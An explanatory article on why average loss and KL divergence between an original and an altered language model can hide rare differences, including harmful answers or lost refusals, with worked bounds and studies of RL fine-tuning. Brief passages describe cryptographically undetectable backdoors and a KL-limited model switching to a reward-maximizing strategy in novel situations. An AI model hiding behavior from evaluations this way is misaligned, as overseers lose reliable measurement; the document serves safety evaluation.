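# How average loss can hide different behavior on rare inputs

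## What average loss measures and what it is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Researchers often alter a model to make it smaller, retrain it, or test a theory of how it works, and then need to know how much the alteration changed it. They usually check by running the original and altered models on the same text and comparing their average prediction error, which summarizes many thousands of predictions in a single number.

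Average loss matters most in interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a network. These explanations are nearly always partial, and average loss is the standard estimate of how much they leave out.

### Loss, KL divergence and total variation

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

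Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 4.6 nats for 0.01. The general formula for cross-entropy compares two whole distributions, but here the "correct" distribution puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 everywhere else, so every term but one vanishes (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). The loss at that position therefore doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens.

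Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and the text "The door is":

| Next token | Original model | Altered model | Original's loss if this token comes next | Altered model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| closed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| locked | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

The alteration raises the loss by 0.18 nats if the next word in the text is "open" and lowers it by 0.69 nats if the next word is "locked", so the comparison depends on which word the writer happened to use.

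KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) removes that dependence. It takes the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token and averages over all tokens, weighting each by its probability under the original model:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040 nats.

Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, explains a second way to read the same figure. KL divergence is how much higher the altered model's expected loss is than the original's when the original model produces the next token, so calculating it requires no human-written continuation. In the example, the original's expected loss is 0.898 nats and the altered model's is 0.938.

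KL divergence depends on which model's probabilities are used as weights. The usual convention takes them from the original model, since that is the standard of comparison. Reversing the weights in the door example gives 0.047 instead of 0.040. The difference can be much larger, because KL divergence has no upper limit. If the altered model gives zero probability to a token the original sometimes produces, the divergence weighted by the original model is infinite. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a model before and after training, and uses both weightings: the earlier model's for answers the earlier model wrote, and the later model's for answers the later model wrote.

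Total variation is a simpler measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event, in this case the event "the next token is *locked*". It ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on differences rather than ratios, so a token whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as one whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

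### Putting an explanation in place of a component

Networks are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because single neurons rarely represent single things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper addressed this problem with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a model's internal activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) as a few active features and reconstructs the activations from them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which an encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder turns h into an approximation x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimizes the squared error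 between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of h, and the penalty keeps most features off most of the time.

That training objective doesn't take the model's predictions into account, and even a small error in the activations might affect something later layers depend on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore test an SAE by substitution in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace x with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the KL divergence and the change in loss at the output. The altered model uses the explanation in place of the original component, so its predictions should get worse if the features left out something the model needs.

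Researchers test circuits in a similar way. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections claimed to carry out a particular task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe finding such subsets as a key goal of the field. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and check how closely the output matches the full network's, which is called faithfulness.

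Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went further in *Circuit Tracing*, replacing the feed-forward blocks throughout an 18-layer model with interpretable features. They studied the resulting "replacement model" as a stand-in for the original, but caution that it may use different mechanisms even on prompts where the two models' outputs agree.

### Loss recovered

A rise of, say, 0.2 nats is hard to judge alone, so most SAE papers rescale it. The procedure in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical and takes three runs over the same text. The first uses the original model, the second sets the activations at the chosen layer to zero, and the third puts the SAE's reconstruction there. Then:

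loss recovered = (loss with the part deleted − loss with the approximation) / (loss with the part deleted − original loss).

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the SAE they studied most closely, so 21% of the loss increase from deletion remained. A much larger SAE scored 94.5%. They advised readers to be very skeptical of these figures because they expected a long tail of features, with more and more of them needed to account for each further bit of loss. Scores have since risen, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports 97–99% for SAEs trained on a model's unmodified activations.

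Whether such a percentage is good depends on the denominator. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the model with the SAE inserted has 3, and the model with the part deleted has 13. Loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. Yet the extra nat is a large loss of predictive skill, because it means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has dropped from 13.5% to 5%. The score is high because deletion raised the loss to 13 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens. If deletion had raised the loss only to 4 nats, the same SAE, still adding one nat, would score 50%.

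Gao and colleagues object to the measure because zeroing the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, is so destructive that even a very poor explanation can score well. They would rather measure how much training compute a model with the same loss would have needed. *Shaped SAEs* reports a result that is consistent with their objection, in which dropping one component of the activations, without using an SAE, still recovered 92–95%.

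Loss recovered can exceed 100%. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), inserting an SAE with 64 active features gave a loss 0.20 nats lower than the original model's, for a score of 103%. An exact copy of the original would have scored 100%, so the altered model was predicting differently and happened to fit the text better, which is all that loss measures. KL divergence measures how far the predictions are from the original model's, so it would have been above zero in this case.

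### The averages inside one score

Whichever measure a researcher picks, the published figure has usually gone through several rounds of averaging.

At each position, KL divergence averages over the whole vocabulary, and tokens can contribute unevenly to that average. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without information about a user's identity, using a bounded measure related to KL divergence and vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. In the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the difference. These were the first tokens of content such as film titles, and seldom function words.

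The second average is over positions. The test in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, so nearly 128,000 predictions count equally. The second half of a common word counts as much as the "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) instead takes the median KL divergence over the positions in each text, then sums the medians across 75 texts. The median for a text does not change if its largest differences get larger.

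Averaging over documents then weights each kind of text by its share of the collection. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the data Bricken and colleagues used, so their model's loss on Arabic would have a weight of about one in 800 in an average over that data.

Weights like these can matter a great deal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives an example using variance explained, which measures how well an SAE reproduces the activations themselves. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, and the paper's SAEs reproduced that direction almost perfectly. They scored 99.96% overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. This error is in the activations and may not carry over to the output, but a weighted average works the same way for loss.

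All three averages depend on the choice of text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses the Pile, a large public text collection, and Delisle and Tan mostly use Wikipedia articles. Web pages are another standard source, but web collections are filtered before they are used for measurement. *Large Language Models*, a set of teaching slides (Wollowski, 2025), describes one of the best known, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which contains 156 billion tokens of English. Its filters remove duplicates, computer code and sentences containing words on a list of offensive terms, so an average over C4 gives very little weight to how a model handles such text.

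Scoring normally uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of a fixed text and its predictions never change what it reads next. If the altered model puts too much probability on "locked" after "The door is", the error raises its loss only at that position, because it then reads the text's real word, as the original model does. When the model is generating text, a sampled "locked" stays in the passage, and the rest may be about finding a key.

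### What "behavior" means

Karvonen and colleagues introduce loss recovered as a measure of how faithfully an SAE preserves the model's original behavior. How accurate this description is depends on what counts as behavior. They also consider a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

The narrowest meaning is the single most probable next token. By this measure, Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which leaves out the easy cases. A change in the top token is called a flip, and research on compressed models has studied flips specifically. The door example contains no flip, since "open" is the most probable token in both models. However, the probability of "locked"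 has doubled, so a program that samples would produce it twice as often.

People who use a model mostly care about properties of the whole answer, not of any one token. For example, they care whether a sum is correct or whether the model refuses a request for help with a poison. Mirzanejad treats such a property as an event, meaning the set of all complete answers that have it. The event's probability is the total probability of those answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behavior of interest. Even a tiny elicitation probability can matter if enough people send the query.

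These levels do not track one another closely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an attempt to find behavioral differences between two models by sampling continuations from both at the positions where their KL divergence was highest, then asking a third model what distinguished the continuations. The method found mostly low-level differences and did not find the more abstract kind the researchers were looking for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of behavior as separate endpoints.

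Suppose an altered model's average loss on ordinary web text is within a few hundredths of a nat of the original's. Someone who wants to rely on the altered model, or on the explanation built into it, needs to know whether it still refuses the requests the original refused and handles unusual prompts the same way. How much of that can they infer from the average loss, and what else would they have to measure?

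## What a small average difference can guarantee

A small average difference between an altered model and the original limits how much of the tested text can show a large change. A small KL divergence at one position also limits how much the probability of any event there can change. But these limits are loose for rare behaviors and long answers, and they apply only to the kinds of text that the researcher tested.

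### Models that share an average

Suppose a researcher compares an original and an altered model at 100,000 positions and calculates the KL divergence at each. At 99,990 positions it is 0.001 nats, and at the other 10 it is 8 nats. The mean is:

(99,990 × 0.001 + 10 × 8) / 100,000 = 0.0018 nats.

A divergence of 8 nats is very large. If the original model is certain of the next token, the altered model gives that token a probability of e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The ten positions supply 44% of the total divergence, yet they raise the mean only from 0.001 to 0.0018. The mean would be the same if every position had a small divergence of 0.0018.

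Other statistics describe the tail, the small share of positions where the models differ most. The 99.9th percentile, for example, is the smallest value that at least 99.9% of positions are at or below. Here it is 0.001, because only 0.01% of positions have a higher divergence. It would still be 0.001 if the ten bad positions had a divergence of 80 nats instead of 8. Estimating high percentiles also requires a lot of text, since only one position in a thousand lies beyond the 99.9th.

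Conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall, is a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst cases, up to a chosen share of the total. In the example, the worst 0.1% of positions are 100 positions, and their mean is (10 × 8 + 90 × 0.001)/100 = 0.80 nats. This is over 400 times the overall mean, which makes the problem easy to notice. But it is still an average, and no position in the example has a divergence near 0.80 nats. It also depends heavily on the chosen share, falling to 0.08 nats for the worst 1% and rising to 8 nats for the worst 0.01%.

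The maximum is 8 nats. It measures the worst case but not how common such cases are, since one position at 8 nats gives the same maximum as a thousand such positions. Testing more text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so maxima from tests of different sizes are hard to compare.

The table compares the example with two other altered models that have the same mean divergence. One has a divergence of 0.0018 nats at every position. The other has a divergence of 0.8 nats at 100 positions and 0.001 nats at the rest.

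| Statistic (nats) | Ten severe changes | Even spread | 100 moderate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.001 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.0018 | 0.80 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.80 |

Measured by the 99.9th percentile, the model with ten severe changes is closer to the original than the model with evenly spread changes. Only the maximum distinguishes the model with ten severe changes from the one with 100 moderate changes.

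### Dilution and cancellation

Averaging dilutes rare differences because each one contributes its size multiplied by its share of the text. An 8-nat change in loss at one position in a million adds 0.000008 nats to the mean, which disappears when a researcher rounds to four decimal places.

If some positions make up a share s of the tested text, their mean KL divergence is at most the overall mean divided by s, because KL divergence is never negative. With an overall mean of 0.0018 nats, the limit is 0.018 nats for a kind of text that makes up a tenth of the test, 1.8 for a thousandth and 18 for a ten-thousandth. The ten severe positions make up a ten-thousandth of the example, so their divergence of 8 nats is well within the limit. Arabic makes up about one part in 800 of the data of Bricken and colleagues, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 nats could be a rise of 8 nats on Arabic and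 none on anything else.

An average can even improve while the tail gets worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained models on a graph-reasoning task and compared each model's distribution over answers with that of the training data. KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between an answer's probability in the data and its probability under the model. The "coverage profile" is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data does. As training went on, KL divergence improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures were about equally good at predicting how often at least one of N sampled answers would be correct when N was small, but coverage was better when N was large.

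Changes in loss can also cancel, because an altered model may predict some of the text better than the original does. Suppose an alteration raises the loss by 8 nats at each of ten positions and lowers it by 0.0008 nats at each of the other 99,990. The mean change is almost zero and loss recovered is almost exactly 100%, even though the altered model predicts much worse than the original at ten positions.

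Changes in loss can cancel out even when no position is extreme. Over a large sample of text, the mean change in loss is the altered model's KL divergence from the text's true distribution minus the original model's. This difference can be zero even when the two models are far from each other. Suppose writers follow "The door is" with "open" and "closed" equally often. An original model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the same expected loss as an altered model that gives them 0.4 and 0.6, but the models have different top choices and the KL divergence between them is 0.08 nats.

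KL divergence can't cancel across positions. Individual tokens can contribute negative amounts, as "locked" did in the earlier example, but the total over the vocabulary at each position is never negative. Unlike a mean loss change of zero, a mean KL divergence of zero therefore guarantees that the two models make identical predictions throughout the tested text.

### Situations the test text leaves out

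If none of the 100,000 positions comes from a request for help with a poison, the altered model's handling of such requests does not affect the mean, the percentiles or the maximum. Checking the tail statistics as well as the mean therefore does not solve this problem.

Testing on text that the original model generates can still miss differences in rare behavior, because that text seldom includes such behavior. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies events as rare as one in a billion answers. At that rate, a million answers sampled from the original model would almost certainly include no example, so a KL divergence averaged over them would give no information about how the altered model continues such an answer once it has begun. Yang and colleagues argue that these events still matter, because a billion people running AI agents could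 produce many one-in-a-billion failures.

A limit on KL divergence can be weak in new situations even when a developer enforces it during training. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good answers, developers often limit how far the model may diverge from an earlier model that only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice with an ideal imitator that keeps some probability on every pattern its data haven't ruled out. When something happens for the first time, this imitator still assigns some probability to people responding in a simple but strange way. The trained model can therefore switch to a simple, reward-maximizing strategy at that moment and add little divergence, even if the people in the data would never behave like that.

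More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized predictor, this happens extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a real language model under a KL limit, and it exploited the same weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can alter a classifier so that no efficient tester who only queries the two versions can find an input on which they differ. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data can't get comparable protection, because a defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker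 used can reconstruct the trigger condition.

### Limits on the share of large changes

By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative, the share of cases at or above a positive value a is at most the mean divided by a. With a mean KL divergence of 0.0018 nats, at most 0.18% of positions can differ by 1 nat or more, and at most 0.0225% can differ by 8 nats or more. In the example of 100,000 positions, at most 22 can therefore differ by 8 nats or more, and 10 actually do. The mean alone can't give a tighter limit, because a model with 22 such positions and almost no difference elsewhere would have about the same mean.

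This guarantee limits how widespread a problem could be, but it doesn't help locate the problem. All 22 positions could be places where the original model refuses a dangerous request. Markov's inequality also doesn't apply to changes in loss, because those can be negative. In the cancellation example, the mean change was zero even though the loss rose by 8 nats at ten positions.

To extend the guarantee beyond the tested positions, a researcher needs a random sample of the relevant text, and the sample's mean can still be misleading. A random tenth of the 100,000 positions would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten severe ones. If it missed them, the reported mean would be 0.001 nats, and Markov's inequality would give a limit that is too low.

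Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for whole answers. The log ratio for a single answer can be negative, so Markov's inequality needs a small correction. In the terms used here, the share of the original model's answers that the altered model makes at least N times less likely is at most:

KL / (ln N − 1), for N greater than e.

If the KL divergence over whole answers is 0.1 nats, then at most 1.7% of the original model's answers can be a thousand times less likely under the altered model. Chen and colleagues show that a worst-case pair of models can reach this limit, but in their graph-reasoning experiments it was often much too pessimistic. The limit covers only answers that the original model gives. For answers that the original almost never gives but the altered model might, a researcher needs a different limit, on the probability of an event.

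### Limits on the change in a behavior

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2), with KL in nats. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, so this limit covers every possible behavior, including those nobody has thought to test. With a mean KL divergence of 0.0018 nats, the average total variation over the tested positions is at most √0.0009, or 0.03. The probability of any event at those positions therefore changed by at most 3 percentage points on average.

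The 2025 paper *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses the inequality to bound how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. The bound is the reference model's rate plus √(2 KL), where the divergence covers whole answers and both models' rates are averages over the same set of prompts. With the tighter term √(KL/2), a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a rise of 10 percentage points. If the reference model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time, the fine-tuned model could give them about 10% of the time without violating the bound.

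The true change is often much smaller than the bound. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own answers after a safety filter removes the unsafe ones. It analyzes an ideal case in which the new model gives only answers that the filter accepts, in the same relative proportions as the original model. If the filter accepts 98% of the original's answers, total variation is exactly 0.02, and the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as correctness, can change by at most 0.02. The KL divergence weighted by the new model is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of about 0.10, five times the true maximum. The KL divergence weighted by the original model is infinite because the new model never gives the rejected answers.

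A sharper bound uses the probability of the behavior itself. Let p be its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered model. Then:

KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two distributions over two outcomes, the behavior and its absence. The bound holds because sorting all possible outputs into two groups discards information, and discarding information can't increase KL divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove a refined form of Pinsker's inequality.

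Suppose there is a position at which the model either begins a harmful answer or doesn't. The original begins one with probability one in a million, and the altered model with probability one in a thousand. The bound is:

0.000001 × ln(0.000001/0.001) + 0.999999 × ln(0.999999/0.999) = −0.000007 + 0.001000 ≈ 0.001 nats.

This is a minimum, but a real model can reach it by keeping the relative probabilities of all other choices unchanged. The harmful answer has become a thousand times more likely, but the divergence is about the same as at each of the 99,990 ordinary positions in the running example. Such a change could occur at any of those positions without showing up in the percentile or the maximum, because the divergence there is below average.

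The reverse change leaves a larger trace. If the original shows a behavior with probability one in a thousand and the altered model with probability one in a million, the bound is:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats.

The divergence is six times as large because it weights each outcome by its probability under the original model, so a one-in-a-thousand outcome gets a thousand times the weight of a one-in-a-million outcome. Even so, 0.006 nats is a very small divergence when a behavior has nearly disappeared, and that behavior might be useful, such as warning the user about a suspicious file.

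A researcher can also solve the inequality for q to find how far a behavior can move under a measured divergence. No formula gives q directly, but a computer can find it numerically, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out for the same two-outcome expression. The table gives results for a divergence of 0.0018 nats at the position where the model chooses.

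| Probability under the original model | Highest probability possible under the altered model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.18% | about 1,800-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.42% | about 4-fold |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 53% | 1.06-fold |

Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 3 percentage points in every row, so the two bounds agree only when the original is evenly divided. The two-outcome bound is much tighter for rare behaviors, limiting the one-in-a-million behavior to 0.18% instead of 3%. A rate of 0.18% would be negligible for an odd choice of adjective but very high for instructions for making a weapon.

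For behaviors that the original almost never shows, the highest possible q is about 1 − e^(−KL), which is nearly equal to the KL divergence when the divergence is small. This limit hardly depends on how rare the behavior was in the original. For example, raising a behavior's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand requires a divergence of only about 0.001 nats.

Weighting by the altered model makes new behaviors count for more. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, uses this version of the two-outcome bound to calculate how far a model must diverge from the original to solve problems it seldom solved before. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% requires at least 2.8 nats when weighted by the altered model, but only 0.7 nats when weighted by the original. Cohen and colleagues favor weighting by the altered model for safety,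 because it heavily penalizes actions that the original model almost never took. They consider a limit on total variation much worse. A limit of 0.01 would let any action, however unlikely before, rise to a probability of 1%.

KL divergences don't add up the way ordinary distances do. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a trusted expert, an imitator of the expert and a new model trained to stay close to the imitator. Suppose the expert never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the new model both take it 0.5% of the time. The divergence between the expert and the imitator, weighted by the expert's probabilities, is 0.005 nats, and the divergence between the new model and the imitator is zero. But the divergence between the new model and the expert, weighted by the new model's probabilities, is infinite. A researcher who wants a guarantee relative to a particular model therefore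 has to measure the divergence from that model directly, rather than add up other divergences.

### Accumulation over a long answer

Small differences between two models accumulate as an answer gets longer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's token probabilities, gives the exact rule. The KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, where the preceding text is sampled from the model whose probabilities weight the average. A researcher can therefore estimate this sum by having the original model write answers and adding up the altered model's divergence from the original at each token. An average over web pages isn't a substitute, because the original model didn't write the preceding text.

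At 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 1,000-token answer is 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √5, or about 2.2, which rules nothing out because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound becomes useless at 2 nats, which this model reaches after 200 tokens. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as an alternative for larger divergences. It limits total variation to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1 but is 0.99998 at 10 nats. At 10 nats, the limit on answers that become less likely rules nothing out for those that have become up to 60,000 times less likely.

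The running example has a much smaller mean of 0.0018 nats, but it also loses most of its guarantee over a long answer. If that mean held for 1,000 tokens, the total would be 1.8 nats. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the probability of a behavior to change by up to 95 percentage points. The two-outcome bound would allow a behavior that the original almost never shows to rise to a probability of about 83%.

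Small differences at each token accumulate because a model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. If an altered model makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% less likely, the whole answer becomes about 23,000 times less likely. Yang and colleagues encounter this when they estimate how often rare events occur by sampling from an altered model and correcting for its difference from the original. Small differences at single tokens can multiply into corrections so uneven that a few answers dominate the estimate.

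But a large total divergence doesn't prove that behavior has changed. Two models might differ slightly in how often they write "but" or "however", which alone could add up to several nats over a long answer. In the graph-reasoning experiments of Chen and colleagues, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the share of answers that the model made far too unlikely did not grow. At 10 nats the guarantee no longer holds, and the behavior may be different or much the same.

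In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) study a related problem in programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. They show that errors can compound because the program's actions affect the situations it meets next. If the program errs with probability ε per step in situations that the expert encounters, its expected extra penalty over T steps can be as high as T²ε, where the penalty for each step is at most 1. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps.

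*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square as the result of never getting back on track. A program that makes its first error at step t and is completely lost afterward gets every remaining step wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that is close to text generation. A program learns to predict the next output in a sequence from the correct previous output, and in use has to rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is:

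T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε at 0.1%, this is 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. A test that supplied the correct previous output at each step, as teacher forcing does, would find about one mistake in 1,000 steps.

How fast errors grow with length depends on how they are penalized. The total penalty can grow with the square of T when a mistake can add to the penalty at every later step. For a yes-or-no property of the whole answer, the probability of at least one error is at most Tε, so this bound grows only in proportion to length. Ross and colleagues prove that the total penalty also grows in proportion to T if the researcher measures the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches, and if the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. An odd adjective may have no further effect, while a wrong digit early in a calculation can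 make everything after it wrong.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that compounding is avoidable. They study programs that learn by minimizing log loss, as language models do, and prove that the gap between program and expert need not grow with task length. Their result requires that the program can represent the expert exactly, that the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, and that the set of possible programs does not become more complex as tasks get longer. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, their imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results for language generation were similar, though less clear-cut. The proof compares whole sequences of actions, so its measure of error already includes any accumulation, unlike an average over single steps.

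Altered models often fail the first of these conditions, because a compressed model, or one with an SAE inserted, usually can't represent the original exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions over whole sequences. In their worst cases, training selects a model whose error grows in proportion to sequence length, even though another model of the same type has a small error at every length. They also prove that no training method that adds up errors token by token can avoid this in general.

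These are worst cases, and many altered models will do much better. To find out whether a particular one does, a researcher has to let it generate full answers and check them for the behavior in question.

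## Where models differ, token by token

A small average difference between models can hide a few severe ones. To find out whether real models differ in this way, researchers measure the difference at every position and look at how the values are spread. Work on long documents had already given them a reason to check, because few tokens in a long text depend on something many pages earlier, and a model that makes poor use of distant passages can still have a good average loss.

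Most of the recent studies compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. In most of them, the training barely changes the model's predictions at the great majority of positions, but a few dozen tokens can account for most of the training's effect on accuracy.

### Divergence at each position

The most detailed of these studies is *Sparse but Critical*, which Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team published in March 2026. It compares the original Qwen2.5-32B with two altered versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative method, and the other with DAPO, which does not penalize divergence from the original and leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Each altered model answered problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. The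 team then ran the original model over the same answers and compared the two models' predictions at every token.

They used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the two models' distributions, calculates the KL divergence of each model from that average, and averages the two results. It is the same whichever model comes first and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For the two models in the "The door is" example, it is 0.011 nats.

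JS divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, although the paper doesn't define a cutoff for "near zero". An average over all positions would therefore reveal very little. Even if the other 2% of positions under SimpleRL all had the maximum divergence, they would add only 0.014 nats to the mean. Yet SimpleRL raised the model's accuracy on these problems from 8% to 26%.

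The measurement leaves out some small changes by design. The models sampled each token from a reduced set, built by adding the most probable tokens until their total probability reached 70%, and the team compared only these sets. In the door example, this step removes "locked", the word whose probability doubled, and the JS divergence drops from 0.011 to 0.001 nats. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and the divergence was still near zero at most positions. But a position with near-zero divergence may still have changed in a way that matters. The harmful answer in the earlier example became a thousand times more likely, yet the JS divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

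On average, the models differed most at the start of an answer, where a model chooses its approach. The difference rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats the result and stops. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also reports the largest KL divergence at the start, whichever of the two models wrote the text. In individual answers, however, large differences can occur anywhere.

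Reinforcement learning tends to change predictions where the original model's uncertainty was high. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the entropy at a token and how much reinforcement learning changed that token's log probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change, and the top 10% for 70%. These results also come from mathematics answers. In the Qwen team's study, SimpleRL fits the same pattern, but DAPO also changed many high-confidence predictions, which a researcher would miss by checking only the uncertain positions.

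The token itself is a poor predictor of where models differ. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence.

At the positions that changed most, the altered model's top token was usually one that was already likely under the original model. It was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the original, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

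One training setup can change a model's predictions at fewer token positions than another, yet produce larger changes at the most affected positions. Researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, using a different cap for each on how much an update could raise a token's probability. The tighter cap left more positions unchanged but led to higher divergence at the most changed positions. During training, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence also rose faster than the lower percentiles.

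### Swapping a few tokens between models

A large divergence at some position doesn't prove that the position affects the answer. The Qwen team tested whether such positions do with cross-sampling, in which two models write one answer together. Before each token, a program calculates the JS divergence between the models' predictions. If it is below a threshold, the main model supplies the token; otherwise the other model does. The team set the threshold between 0.03 and 0.1 nats for the Qwen2.5-32B models. They also limited the number of swaps, then let the main model finish alone, to see how accuracy changed with each additional swap.

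The table shows how many swaps it took to bring the main model's accuracy to roughly the other model's level. Only swaps that changed the token are counted.

| AIME problems | Training method | Main model | Share of tokens swapped | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Original | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| 2024 | SimpleRL | Altered | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
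| 2024 | DAPO | Original | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024 | DAPO | Altered | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
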